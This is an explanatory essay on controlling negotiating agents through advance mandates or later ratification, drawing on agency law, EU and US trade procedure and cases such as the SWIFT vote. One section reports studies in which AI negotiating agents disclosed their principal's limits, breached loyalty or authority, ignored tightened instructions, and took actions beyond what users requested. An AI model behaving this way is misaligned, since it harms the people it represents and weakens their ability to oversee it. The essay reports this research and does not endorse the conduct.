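# Negotiating mandates compared with ratification of the finished agreement

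## Two ways to control someone who negotiates for you

People, firms and governments often send someone else to negotiate for them. The two main ways to control the result are to give instructions before the talks begin and to keep the right to accept or refuse the terms afterwards. Both practices are old. Sellers of houses tell their brokers the lowest price they will take, trade unions put wage settlements to a vote of their members, and the governments of the European Union use both methods when the European Commission negotiates trade agreements for them. People who let software buy parts, sell a bicycle or dispute a bill now face the same choice.

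### One purchase, run twice

A company that makes pumps needs 10,000 bearings. Its usual supplier would charge $4.30 each and deliver in six weeks. The company hopes to get better terms and sends a buyer to talk to a second manufacturer.

Suppose first that the company instructs the buyer in writing to pay no more than $4.00 a bearing, get good delivery terms, and sign when satisfied. Nobody else at the company will see the contract before it takes effect. The buyer signs at $3.90 with delivery in eight weeks, which the buyer thinks is good enough. The contract also commits the company to buy the same quantity next year, which the instructions did not cover.

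Now suppose the company sets no ceiling but keeps the right to reject the finished agreement. The buyer returns with a draft at $4.10 and delivery in three weeks. The purchasing director had hoped for $4.00, but if she refuses, the company pays $4.30 and waits six weeks, so she accepts.

In both runs, the company is the *principal*, the person or body someone else negotiates for. The buyer is the *agent*, which may be a person, an institution or an AI system. The written instruction is a *mandate*, which is set before bargaining starts and limits or directs what the agent may agree to. The director's yes or no is *ratification*, the principal's decision to accept or refuse an agreement once its terms exist.

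The price ceiling in the mandate is a *hard limit*, because anyone can check for a breach by comparing two numbers. "Good delivery terms" is an *objective*, because the agent has to judge how far a contract meets it. The old supplier's offer is the company's *no-deal outcome*, what it has left if the talks fail or it refuses the draft.

*Discretion* is the range of agreements an agent can choose among without breaking its mandate or having the agreement rejected. With the ceiling, the buyer could sign at any price up to $4.00. Without it, and with equal delivery times, the buyer could bring back any price below $4.30 and still expect approval. Ratification therefore gave the buyer up to 30 cents more discretion on price, or $3,000 on the whole order. It gave the buyer less discretion on other terms, because the director could have seen next year's purchase in the draft and rejected it.

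Lawyers build control into the definition of an agent. In the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of US common law, the agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". The principal needs only the right to control the agent and doesn't have to use it, according to the definition by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, in *Agent and Principal*. Economists use the word more loosely. As DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, their meaning covers many relationships where one party's decisions affect another's interests but the first has no legal power to represent the second. Both legal definitions describe agents as persons, but researchers have begun to apply the vocabulary to software, as Liu (2026) does in *Faithful Delegates?*, a test of AI negotiators.

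### Why agents stray

An agent may want something other than what the principal wants. A buyer on commission earns money by closing the deal, and a salaried one may not want to spend a fourth day haggling over ten cents. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, an economic model of who really decides inside firms, Aghion and Tirole (1997) give the usual reasons why a subordinate recommends the wrong project: it brings him private benefits, helps his career or saves him work. Diplomats have a further motive. Frennhoff Larsén writes in *The EU in International Negotiations* that a concluded deal raises their standing, so negotiators on opposite sides may help each other sell it at home.

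The agent usually also knows more than the principal. The principal often hired the agent for that knowledge, and only the agent hears both sides. Frennhoff Larsén describes negotiators who understate to their own side how much the other side can concede. The director in the example cannot tell whether $4.10 was the seller's lowest price or just the point where the buyer stopped pushing.

Even a perfectly loyal agent can misunderstand its instructions. Under the American Law Institute's text, an agent's authority depends on what it reasonably believes the principal wants, so a badly worded instruction can authorise a purchase that the principal never had in mind. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical account of delegation to AI, describes a further step in which an AI agent translates its mandate into intentions and a policy of its own. It identifies this step as one of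 the first places where delegation can fail. The mandate itself may also be faulty. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a proposal for commitments that AI agents cannot break, gives the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so the agent can satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip.

Which control works better depends on the cause of the problem. A hard limit works well against an agent with different aims, because checking the agreement against the limit only requires comparing two numbers, whatever the agent's motives. It does not help if the principal set the limit in the wrong place. Ratification may catch a misunderstanding if someone notices the dates, but it suffers most when the agent knows more than the principal, who judges the draft largely on what the agent chooses to report.

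Limits stop an untrustworthy agent from doing what the principal dislikes, but they also stop a trustworthy one from doing some things the principal would have welcomed. If the second manufacturer had offered the bearings at $4.05 with delivery in one week, a loyal buyer under the $4.00 ceiling would have had to refuse. The economics paper *Delegation and discretion* models this trade-off. The greater the risk of a bad agent, the less discretion the principal should give.

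### Where the principal can act

A negotiation through an agent passes through five stages.

| Stage | What happens | What the principal can do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The principal chooses an agent and writes the mandate | Set hard limits and objectives; say which matters must come back for a decision |
| Talks | The agent and the other side exchange offers | Monitor, change the instructions, answer questions, dismiss the agent |
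| Provisional terms | The negotiators have a draft that does not yet bind | Read it, ask about it, send the agent back |
| Approval | The principal gives its answer | Accept or refuse |
| Performance | The parties deliver and pay | Check what arrives against the contract; hold the agent to account |

In the first run the company acted only at the top of this table, and in the second mainly at approval. Meunier and Nicolaïdis (1999), in *Who Speaks for Europe?*, use a similar sequence for European trade talks, with a different term for the agent's freedom at each stage. A loose mandate gives the agent flexibility, light supervision during the talks gives it autonomy, and a principal that does not insist on a veto at the end gives it authority. More of one can make up for less of another. Meunier and Nicolaïdis report that some insiders thought the Commission had to give up authority at the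 end because it had been so free at the outset.

A principal can also control the agent during the talks, by sending new instructions or by ending the agent's authority altogether, even if that breaks a contract with the agent, as DeMott notes. The agent can also ask the principal a question before it commits, which is called *escalation*. Under the mandates in Liu's test, the AI agent may accept an offer alone at or above one threshold, may never accept one below an absolute limit, and must ask first about anything in between. New instructions help only if the agent follows them. When Liu's simulated principal tightened its limit partway through, 13% of the agreements that followed met the old limit but not the new one.

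Provisional terms should have their own stage because the principal can see specific terms while there is still time to change them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that deal across organisations, recommends that both agents set out the terms in a structured form before either commits. It also recommends a cooling-off period before transactions clear, to give principals time to intervene.

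The principal has fewer options by the approval stage. Frennhoff Larsén, following the political scientist Robert Putnam, treats a demand to amend one clause as a refusal, because the other side must then reopen the talks. Adding control earlier also has drawbacks, because monitoring takes effort and constant interference can make the agent worse at its job.

### Three tests of being in charge

A principal can be in charge of a negotiation in three different senses, and may well have one without the others:

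- authorship, the extent to which its own wishes determined the terms;
- effective refusal, its ability to say no at a cost it can bear;
- understanding, its knowledge of what the agreement commits it to.

A rough test for authorship is whether the contract would change if the company wanted something different. If the company had written $3.80 into the mandate, the buyer could not have signed at $3.90. In the second run, the draft would still have come back at $4.10 even if the director had privately hoped for $3.80. A mandate therefore chiefly serves authorship. Ratification adds some, because an agent that expects a refusal at $4.50 will not bring back a draft at that price, but the agent is then guided by the company's limit, not its preference.

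Instructions to a negotiator can strongly shape the terms. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The patience figures in the agents' prompts accounted for 90% of the variation that the experimental design produced in how buyer and seller split the gain. A firm that filled in that figure without much thought would have greatly influenced its contracts while hardly expressing a wish. Influence over the terms is therefore evidence of authorship only where the principal meant something by the instruction.

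Ratification mainly protects the ability to refuse an agreement effectively. In the second run, refusing would have meant losing $2,000 and three weeks, which the company could bear. If the usual supplier had gone bankrupt, the director would have had the same right to refuse, but it would have been much less useful. Under the mandate, the company could no longer refuse once the buyer had signed, although by setting the ceiling it had refused in advance every contract above $4.00. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes a comparable pair of ideas in Hanna Pitkin's account, in which formal representation has the dimensions of authorization and accountability. The comparison is loose because removing a representative does not undo what she agreed to.

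Neither method guarantees that the people being represented understand the agreement. The company in the first run did not know about next year's bearings. In the second run, the director could have found a clause about them only by looking for it, and she may have had thirty other drafts on her desk.

Aghion and Tirole show why a principal in her position often approves anyway. In their model the principal has the formal right to decide and learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*. The agent learns enough with probability *e*. The principal's best project is worth *B* to her, and the agent's favourite is worth on average a fraction *α* of that. Her expected payoff, after the cost *g* of informing herself, is

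*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)*

If *B* = 100, *E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.6, the principal can expect 58.6 before costs, of which only 10 comes from choices she makes herself. In nine cases out of ten, she can do no better than approve whatever the agent proposes, because she has no better information and the agent's favourite is still worth something to her. Real control has therefore passed to the agent. Overload and urgency make this worse by leaving her less time to learn. Ratifying a contract gives even less control than the authority in this model, because an informed principal in the model can pick her own favourite project, while the director can only fall back on the old supplier.

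In the law of agency, some kinds of consent require understanding. Before a principal can validly excuse conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty, the American Law Institute's text requires the agent to disclose the material facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, unless the principal already knows them or does not wish to know them.

### What changes when the agent is an AI system

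AI agents can negotiate faster and more often than the people they act for can follow. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses them for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that in Anthropic's Project Deal they traded employees' belongings without a person in the loop. They also report that a single competition ran 182,812 negotiations between AI agents. Reviewing the results at five minutes each would take one person more than seven years of full-time work. Agents can also bargain over warranty, liability, payment dates and data use all at once, with little of the fatigue that leads human negotiators to leave standard clauses alone.

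This makes ratification harder. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends pausing high-consequence actions for human review and accepts that these pauses reduce speed and scale. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of what AI agents can do, warns that requests for approval may come too often, be too technical, or arrive after the decision that mattered.

People who can give instructions in advance do not always use them to make decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some people approved each action separately. Others wrote standing rules (allow, ask or never) for four kinds of action, such as spending money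 or deleting something. The rule-writers blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of their mandate to case-by-case approval, and users had consented to 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. The agent did not bargain with anyone, and the designs differed in several respects, so the results do not show whether mandates or ratification work better for negotiations. They do give reason to doubt that a person's approval shows much about what the person wanted.

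Hard limits can screen out some bad contracts without a human reader. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest class of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle class and none for the strongest. An automatic profit check would catch these contracts. Other failures are harder to detect. Liu tested 17 openly available models, none of them among the largest, and 48% of their agreements involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. All but one of the models revealed the principal's limit to the other side more often than they broke it, and a principal who read only the finished contract would not learn that the limit had been revealed.

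## How negotiating mandates are written, supervised and enforced

Governments write longer mandates than the pump company's single sentence, and the European Union has published enough of its own to show how they work in practice. In EU trade policy, the principal is the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member governments meet and vote. The agent is the European Commission, the EU's executive. In the United States, Congress has instead listed its aims in a law and promised the president a quick vote on the finished agreement if he followed the rules.

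### The European procedure

Article 207 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) covers trade agreements. It adds some special rules to the treaty's Article 218, which covers agreements with other countries in general. Together they set out four steps before the formal talks begin:

1. The Commission recommends negotiations to the Council. It has usually sounded out the other country already. According to Transport & Environment's *Briefing on the life cycle of EU trade agreements* (2016), a legal guide from a campaign group, this informal "scoping exercise" may take months or even years.
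2. The Council authorises the talks. Most trade agreements need a qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. A few subjects need unanimity, such as trade in cultural services where an agreement could endanger the EU's cultural and linguistic diversity.
3. The Council may give the Commission negotiating directives, which are the mandate proper. The Commission often writes the first draft.
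4. The Council appoints a special committee of national officials, and the Commission must consult it during the talks. For trade this is the Trade Policy Committee. It met every Friday when Transport & Environment described it, and Commission staff called it the meeting with the mother-in-law.

Negotiations need the Council's authorisation, but the Council does not have to issue directives. Under Article 218 it "may" address them to the negotiator, and Article 207 has similar wording. In practice the Council issues directives for most negotiations. The committee is optional under Article 218, whereas Article 207 is written on the assumption that trade talks will have one.

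During the talks, the Commission must stay within any directives and report regularly to the committee and the European Parliament. Once negotiators have a text, the Council votes on whether to sign it and later votes on whether to conclude it, in most cases with the Parliament's consent.

### What a published mandate contains

In April 2019 the Council authorised talks with the United States on abolishing tariffs on industrial goods. The Vocal Europe policy brief *Are EU-US trade talks going to fail* records that France voted against and Belgium abstained. France had to accept the mandate anyway, as any outvoted member of a collective principal must.

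The EU's 2019 mandate for negotiations with the United States came in two parts. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations with the United States* (2019) gave permission, excluded agricultural products and declared the directives for an earlier and much broader transatlantic agreement obsolete. The Council of the EU's *Directives for the negotiations with the United States of America* (2019) set out 13 points for the negotiators in four pages.

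The Council had written a different kind of mandate in 2013, for talks with Australia on emissions trading. Companies in such a scheme must hold an allowance for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit, and the two sides wanted to accept each other's allowances. This mandate is also public, as the Council of the EU's *Draft Council Decision authorising the Commission to open negotiations* (2014). The table sorts some terms from both mandates into hard limits and objectives.

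| Term | Talks with | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement covers industrial goods, meaning everything outside a World Trade Organization list of farm products | United States | Hard limit | Compare the goods in the draft with the list |
| Before talks conclude, the United States has removed its special tariffs on EU steel and aluminium | United States | Hard limit | Look up the US tariffs in force |
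| The EU recognises allowances only from a mandatory scheme with "an absolute emissions cap" | Australia | Hard limit | Read the Australian legislation |
| Tariffs not abolished at once disappear "in an appropriate time frame" | United States | Objective | Judge how long each industry needs |
| The agreement creates "jobs and growth" | United States | Objective | Forecast its economic effects |
| The Australian scheme requires "meaningful emission reduction efforts" | Australia | Objective | Decide how much effort is meaningful |

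Neither mandate contains a limit as simple as the $4.00 ceiling for the bearings, such as a maximum concession, a minimum number of allowances or a deadline. Most of the hard limits restrict what the talks may cover or specify what the other side must have done first. Someone still has to read the documents, but two honest readers would usually agree on whether the Commission had kept to these limits, while they could disagree at length about what counts as "appropriate".

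Some terms involve both fact and judgment. Under point 9 of the American mandate, the agreement should let the EU suspend "substantially equivalent" concessions if the United States imposed certain new trade measures. Reading the draft would show whether it contained this clause, but deciding whether a particular suspension was equivalent would take judgment. Point 12 required the Commission to suspend the talks if the United States broke its July 2018 promise not to impose new national-security tariffs on the EU during the negotiations. If the United States used other trade laws against EU exports, the Commission could choose whether to suspend the talks.

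The Commission's own draft survives, which makes it possible to see what the governments changed. The European Commission's *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2019) had 11 points. The governments left the rule on which goods the agreement would cover exactly as the Commission had written it, along with the condition on steel and aluminium. They changed the following:

- tariffs were to disappear in an "appropriate" time frame instead of a "short" one;
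- the dispute settlement mechanism had to be "effective and binding", where the Commission had written "appropriate";
- the Commission had to arrange a study of the agreement's economic, environmental and social effects, and take account of the results;
- the Commission had to consult the Trade Policy Committee regularly on rules of origin, which decide where a product counts as made, and also before suspending the talks;
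- the Commission had to keep businesses and civil society informed.

Much of the new wording gave the Commission more to consider and more people to consult. Only the word "binding" clearly narrowed what it could sign, and the slower timetable gave it more discretion. The Commission had largely written its own hard limits, but the governments may still have shaped them, because it had every reason to propose limits they would accept. The text of a mandate is therefore poor evidence of who first wanted what.

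### How far the Council can steer the talks

A principal that has issued a mandate may still want to decide each move during the talks, as the Council tried to do in the Australian negotiations. National officials wanted a closer role than the Commission had proposed, so the Council added a section on procedure requiring a written report after every session and at least every quarter. Under the same section, the special committee or the Council would establish "detailed negotiating positions" where appropriate, and the committee would meet before each session to set positions or give guidance.

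The Commission took the Council to court. The European Parliament supported the Commission, and eight governments supported the Council. Their arguments appear in the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment, *European Commission v Council of the European Union* (2015, Case C-425/13). The Commission argued that directives should contain only the aims and policy choices to defend in the talks, and that it should decide how to negotiate. The Council replied that if it could refuse permission to negotiate, it could also attach conditions to that permission.

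Poland gave the most practical argument for control during the talks. It argued that refusing a finished agreement would damage relations with the other country, so the Council needed to steer the negotiations before it faced that choice. On this argument, the Council's right to refuse might not amount to effective refusal.

The Court upheld most of the procedure. The Council may require regular written reports, early notice of the issues and consultation on any major problem. The Commission must give the special committee all the information it needs to follow the talks, including the other side's positions. Without this information, the committee could not give useful advice, and the Council would not know enough about a draft it would later have to approve.

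The Court struck out the power to set positions. The Council had claimed that the positions would guide the Commission without obliging it to achieve any particular result, but the judges concluded from the wording and its context that the Council had meant them to be binding. The committee has only an advisory role under the treaty, so it could not issue binding positions. The Council could not issue them either, because its power to draw up directives does not extend to imposing detailed positions on the negotiator.

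The Court removed one sentence and four words. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the Advocate General, who gives the Court an independent opinion before it rules, had accepted the reporting duty but recommended annulling the whole section on procedure.

The judgment leaves unclear how specific a directive can be before it becomes a detailed negotiating position. The requirement of an absolute emissions cap was quite specific and it stood, but nobody had challenged it. The safest reading is that the Council may write demanding terms into the mandate, follow the talks closely and give advice the Commission is free to reject. It cannot have its committee fix the Commission's position before each session.

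Delgado (2015) discusses the case as a dispute over the Commission's room for manoeuvre. It was also a dispute over information, and the Council won on that point. Unlike the purchasing director in the bearings example, the Council's committee can insist on knowing what the other side has offered.

### The American method

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, but the president's officials negotiate trade agreements. For decades Congress dealt with this division of power through temporary laws, later called Trade Promotion Authority. The most recent was the Bipartisan Congressional Trade Priorities and Accountability Act of 2015.

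The act lists many negotiating objectives, on subjects from agriculture and services to digital trade and currency manipulation. Most are objectives in the sense used here. One is to win opportunities for American farm exports "substantially equivalent" to those that foreign farm exports enjoy in the United States. A negotiator can honestly claim progress on such an aim in almost any agreement.

The act also let the president cut certain tariffs by proclamation, without a further vote, but tariffs above 5% could be cut by no more than half. As passed, it denied the quick vote to agreements with countries in the lowest category of the State Department's human trafficking report.

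The duties to consult were more precise than most of the objectives. The president had to notify Congress 90 days before opening talks and 90 days before signing, and publish the text 60 days before signing. Any member of Congress could ask to see negotiating documents, including classified ones. Each chamber also had an advisory group to follow the talks, a role similar to the Trade Policy Committee's.

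In return, Congress promised to vote on the agreement within a fixed time and without amendments. The main sanction was the loss of that promise. If both chambers passed a resolution that the president had failed to notify or consult them, or that the agreement failed to make progress towards the objectives, the agreement went back to ordinary procedure, in which Congress could amend the bill or never vote on it. Congress itself judged whether an objective had been met, so no court had to decide.

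This sanction has advantages over anything in the European procedure. A principal can use it without having to accept the agreement or reject it outright. It also applies to failures of process, which are easier to establish than failures to pursue an aim. But it depends on politicians wanting to use it. A majority has little reason to punish a missed consultation if it likes the agreement, and if it doesn't, it can simply vote the agreement down.

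Each chamber of Congress controls its own rules, so it can also withdraw the quick vote without using the procedure in the act. The House of Representatives suspended the timetable in April 2008, under the previous version of the law, after President George W. Bush sent it a trade agreement with Colombia before House leaders were ready. Congress did not approve the agreement until 2011.

The 2015 act covered only agreements signed before 1 July 2021. No successor was in force when the Trump administration negotiated its tariff deals in 2025.

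### The tariff deals of 2025

The administration called several of these deals reciprocal trade agreements and signed two of them, with Malaysia and Cambodia, in October 2025. Congress had set no current objectives for them and had not promised a quick vote. The nearest thing to a mandate was the president's own executive order of 2 April 2025, which imposed tariffs under an emergency powers law. The order allowed him to lower a country's tariff if it took significant steps to remedy what he considered unfair trade and aligned itself sufficiently with the United States on economic and national security matters.

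These objectives set almost no firm limits, and the president judged whether a country had met them. They could still serve as instructions to the US Trade Representative, who negotiates on the president's behalf, but they gave Congress no control over the president.

The EU's deal with the United States also departed from the usual method. President Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reached it at Turnberry, Scotland, in July 2025, and the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) followed on 21 August. Verfassungsblog's *Avoiding the Turnberry Trap* (2026), an analysis on a constitutional law site, describes the result as a political agreement that is not legally binding.

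According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs, the Council issued no negotiating directives for this deal and set up no special committee, so the member states were presented with a finished deal. The post treats both as legal requirements, but Article 218 makes directives optional. The complaint about authorisation and consultation is harder to dismiss, because Article 207 requires both for trade agreements. A defender of the Commission could answer that Article 207 governs agreements in the legal sense, and that this deal only stated what each side intended to do. If so, an agent can avoid the whole mandate procedure by negotiating something that isn't formally binding.

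The 2019 mandate would have been a poor fit for the 2025 agreement. It excluded agriculture, whereas the text published by the US Department of Commerce includes better access to the EU for American dairy products, pork, soybean oil and many other products. The mandate called for both sides to abolish industrial tariffs, but in 2025 the EU agreed to abolish its own while the United States kept a 15% tariff on most European goods. Before concluding the talks, the Commission would also have had to confirm that the United States had removed its steel and aluminium tariffs, which stood at 50%.

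Breaking three terms of an old mandate does not show that the Commission acted against its governments' wishes in 2025. The American threat of higher tariffs had made having no deal much worse for those governments than in 2019, and they may have preferred this deal to a trade war. If so, the old limits would have blocked a deal they wanted, as the $4.00 ceiling could have done.

The governments got a say later, because the EU had to pass two regulations to carry out its side of the deal. The European Parliament's *Implementation of certain tariff aspects of the 2025 EU-US framework agreement* records that the Council adopted its position on them in November 2025, accepting the one on lobster unchanged and adding three elements to the other. The Parliament paused its work in January 2026, when Trump threatened several member states with tariffs over Greenland. In May 2026, ten months after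 the main terms were set, negotiators for the EU institutions agreed on how to implement the deal, as Corlin (2026) reported in *EU Parliament approves implementation of US tariff deal under pressure from Trump*.

### Influence before the mandate exists

The rules on what a principal may do do not show whether the agent obeys. Political scientists disagree about how much freedom the Commission has in practice, and much of the disagreement is about what it does before a mandate exists.

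*The tables have turned on the European Commission* (Gastinger, 2015) provides the most detailed evidence, covering four agreements between the EU and India. For the 1973 and 1981 agreements, Gastinger used Commission and Council archives, including internal minutes and successive drafts. For the 1993 agreement and the free trade talks authorised in 2007, he relied on specialised news agencies, public documents and a request for access to Commission papers.

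In the early 1970s the Commission met Indian officials repeatedly before the Council had issued any directives, and Gastinger found no sign that member states attended. The Commission wanted a strong joint body to run the agreement. About half of its draft directives listed that body's powers, and it threatened to suspend the talks if the governments rejected them. The governments removed all the disputed powers anyway.

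The mandate's apparent success became less clear when the official talks opened and India itself asked for a stronger joint body. France and Italy objected to one Indian proposal, and the Commission replied that the proposal did not go beyond the directives. The final agreement gave the body fewer powers than the Commission had wanted but more than the governments had first intended to allow.

The second agreement followed a similar course, except that the Commission seems to have been more careful. Its officials had considered a fund, with money from both sides, that the joint body could manage, but they did not mention it when they reported to the Council on the preliminary talks. India later demanded money for the body and offered to contribute. France had attached a note to the directives insisting that the body's powers should not grow, but the Commission initialled an agreement that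 let the body decide how to use any funds it received.

The evidence is weakest on the link between the Commission and India. Gastinger has no direct evidence that they discussed the fund in advance. He infers it partly from how closely India's proposals matched the Commission's earlier ideas, and accepts that we may never know whether India would have asked for a stronger body unprompted. Still, the archives show what the Commission wanted before the governments gave their instructions, which the final agreement alone could not have shown. They also show that a mandate can fail without being breached, since the 1973 directives did not grant the disputed powers or forbid the Commission to accept them when India asked.

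Governments later closed much of this gap. From 1992 they took part in high-level preparatory meetings with India, and annual ministerial meetings followed. When a group of officials explored a free trade agreement in 2006, member states did not attend the meetings, but the Commission briefed the trade committee and showed it a draft report. Gastinger concludes that the Council now tightly controlled the Commission, which had earlier been almost completely free. The Council adopted the 2007 directives four months after receiving the draft, and he takes this speed as a further sign that governments had been involved early. It could equally mean that they agreed with the Commission. There is less evidence for the tight control than for the earlier freedom, because the internal papers were not yet open.

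### Supervision during the talks

Gastinger also explains why governments have to do so much of the monitoring themselves. A principal can inspect its agent's work regularly or wait for complaints from people whose interests suffer. Waiting takes less effort, but it works badly in talks between two parties because few outsiders know what is being proposed. Leaks are more likely when many countries take part.

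Monitoring the Commission takes skilled staff, and some governments have more of them than others. Adriaensen, in *Politics without Principals*, surveyed the national representatives on the Council's working parties, then interviewed some of them to check and interpret the answers. Their capacity to monitor varied substantially, and those with more capacity were also more inclined to exert control. The survey cannot establish causation, since a government that cares about trade may both hire more experts and intervene more. Still, the finding suggests that although all members have the same right to supervise, in practice it may favour those with the best-staffed ministries.

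Instructions can also be too vague to supervise. Da Conceicao-Heldt (2011) studied the Doha round, the world trade talks that began in 2001, using reports from the news agency Agence Europe and interviews with Commission and Council officials. Before ministers met in Hong Kong in 2005 and negotiators met in Geneva in 2006, member states had become even more opposed to further concessions on agriculture. The Commission still made a further offer that included such concessions.

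She argues that it could do so because the mandate was vague, the governments sent conflicting messages, and they had split into two camps of nearly equal size. When principals are divided like this, there is no majority to tighten the instructions, and the agent can usually point to some governments that support what it has done. The study shows that an agent may go ahead even when it knows that many of its principals object, but it follows only one subject in one set of talks, so it cannot establish how much each factor contributed.

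Some governments accused the Commission of breaking its mandate in the Doha farm talks between 2003 and 2005. Padurariu (2011), in *The European Commission and International Trade Negotiations*, examined these accusations using official documents, news releases and earlier research, and found that the Commission's freedom to negotiate either grew or stayed largely the same. When a mandate is vague, one government's accusation is weak evidence of a breach. It is also a weak sanction, because only the Council acting together could change the mandate or refuse the result.

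### When nobody sees a conflict

Mandates may restrain the Commission more than this history might suggest. If the Commission avoids proposals that its member governments would reject, open conflict will be rare even if the governments control it completely. Studies that look for breaches and quarrels would then miss most of the control, because the Commission adjusts its proposals before anyone needs to object.

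An uncontrolled agent may also avoid open conflict if the governments do not notice what it does or do not care enough to complain. Political scientists call this problem *observational equivalence*, meaning that two different explanations predict the same visible facts. Damro (2007) compared the EU's part in an international network of competition authorities with its part in the World Trade Organization between 2001 and 2006. He found the problem more likely in trade policy and advised caution in using the principal-agent model to explain that policy.

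The bearings example has the same difficulty. If the buyer always returns with contracts at $3.90, the $4.00 ceiling may be keeping the price down, or the buyer may never have wanted to pay more. The contracts look the same either way, so the company would need to know what the buyer would have done without the ceiling.

Gastinger's archives come closest to such evidence, because they record what the Commission wanted before the Council intervened. They support both readings. The Commission dropped its list of powers from the directives when the governments resisted, then accepted some of those powers again when India raised the subject. Da Conceicao-Heldt's case is harder to explain by anticipation, since the Commission made its offer despite known opposition. It could still have been anticipating its principals' votes, rather than their wishes, if it calculated that the opponents were too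 few to stop it.

*The Limits of Information Asymmetry*, by Kerremans and Coremans, provides some of the best evidence that the Commission does look ahead. It draws on interviews with trade officials and fieldwork on informal technical meetings, where the Commission discusses current negotiations with member states. The Commission runs these meetings itself, although the Trade Policy Committee already exists for the same purpose. The meetings have no legal basis, agendas, minutes or attendance lists.

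Kerremans and Coremans found that the Commission organises extra supervision of itself to reduce the risk that member states will be unable to approve the final agreement. It shares information that governments would otherwise lack and learns in return what they can accept. But the arrangement depends on the Commission's goodwill. Without minutes, a government that missed a meeting has no record of what the Commission disclosed.

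These findings also complicate any comparison of mandates with ratification. If the Commission keeps EU governments informed because it fears they will reject the agreement, then some of its apparent obedience to the mandate is an effect of the later vote. Governments have both methods in nearly every EU trade negotiation, so none of these studies can measure what a mandate would achieve alone. The 2025 deal is the nearest thing to a test without directives, but it is a poor test because the Commission was negotiating under the threat of higher tariffs and might have brought back much the same terms with a mandate.

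## What approval of a finished agreement can and cannot do

The European Parliament decides on a trade agreement by simple majority and cannot amend it (Uyar Okcu, *European Commission in CETA Negotiations*, 2025), so its members can only accept or refuse the whole text. Trade union members usually have the same choice when they vote on a wage settlement.

### One package against no deal

A ratifier compares the draft with the no-deal outcome, as the purchasing director did when she accepted bearings at $4.10 although she had hoped for $4.00. She can refuse any draft worse than the old supplier's offer, but this right does not help her choose among better ones.

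She also has to accept the bad clauses with the good ones. The draft saves her $2,000 on the order, in addition to the three weeks. Suppose it also includes next year's purchase, which she would pay $1,000 to remove, and a warranty exclusion, which she would pay $900 to remove. The whole draft is still better than no deal, so she accepts it. The negotiators could keep adding clauses she dislikes until the draft was no better than the old supplier's offer.

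Refusal also tends to do more harm the longer the talks go on. If the buyer took three weeks to get the draft, the six-week wait for delivery from the old supplier starts only now, and the pump factory has used up three weeks' worth of its bearings. She can't recover the lost time, but the shortage is a good reason to accept a draft she might have refused earlier. Her company's reputation also suffers if sellers learn that it rejects what its own buyer has agreed. In *The Role of the European Parliament in the Implementation of Trade Agreements*, Weiß describes the same pressure on the Parliament, because a veto after long negotiations damages the EU's credibility abroad.

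### Why few refusals prove little

Ratifiers rarely reject a finished agreement. The European Parliament has consented to nearly every trade agreement put to it since the Treaty of Lisbon gave it a veto in December 2009.

The best-known figures on how often trade union members reject settlements are almost sixty years old, so they are weak evidence about unions today. William Simkin, who directed the US Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, reported in 1968 that union members had rejected about 9% of settlements in the cases his mediators actively handled in fiscal year 1964, and about 14% in 1967. Mediators tend to join the difficult negotiations, so the rate for all contracts was probably lower.

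A low rejection rate may mean that the agent is avoiding terms its principal would reject. It may also mean that the principal is approving everything because refusing would be too damaging, in which case the agent can largely ignore the vote. The lack of open quarrels between the Council and the Commission is ambiguous in the same way.

A parliament can both influence negotiations and vote on the finished agreement. Weiß suggests that because the Parliament can influence the terms during the talks, it may be less willing to reject the result.

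A high rejection rate is no easier to interpret than a low one. When members vote down a settlement that their own negotiators recommended, the negotiators have usually misjudged what members would accept. The rise in rejections that Simkin reported might mean that members had become more independent, or that union leaders had become worse at judging them. It is more useful to ask what a ratifier would have lost by refusing, and whether the negotiator changed any terms because of the coming vote.

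### Two refusals by the European Parliament

SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began searching these messages for signs of terrorist financing, and in 2009 the EU negotiated an interim agreement that allowed the searches to continue. According to Greens/EFA, a party group in the European Parliament that opposed the agreement, the Council approved it one day before the Treaty of Lisbon took effect. The agreement came into force on 1 February 2010, before the full Parliament had voted.

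Ten days later the Parliament refused its consent by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions. Both sides had already signed the agreement, but the refusal left it with no legal effect, according to the official summary in the European Parliament's *EU/USA agreement* (2010). The result was less certain than the final margin suggests, because a motion to postpone the vote had failed by only 305 to 290.

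The Parliament accompanied its refusal with specific requests. It had stated its conditions in September 2009, before the Council approved the agreement. It wanted access to the negotiating documents and confirmation that the transfers would exclude large batches of data, such as those on payments within the single euro payments area. In February 2010 it repeated these requests and asked the Commission to start work on a long-term agreement.

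The negotiators came back with new terms within five months. An EU official in the United States could now block the extraction of data, and Europol, the EU's police agency, would check each American request, as MaltaToday reported in *EP clears way for reworked SWIFT deal*. The Parliament approved this version in July by 484 votes to 109. Pop reports in *Sighs of relief as EU parliament approves 'Swift' deal* that members had won further American concessions only the week before.

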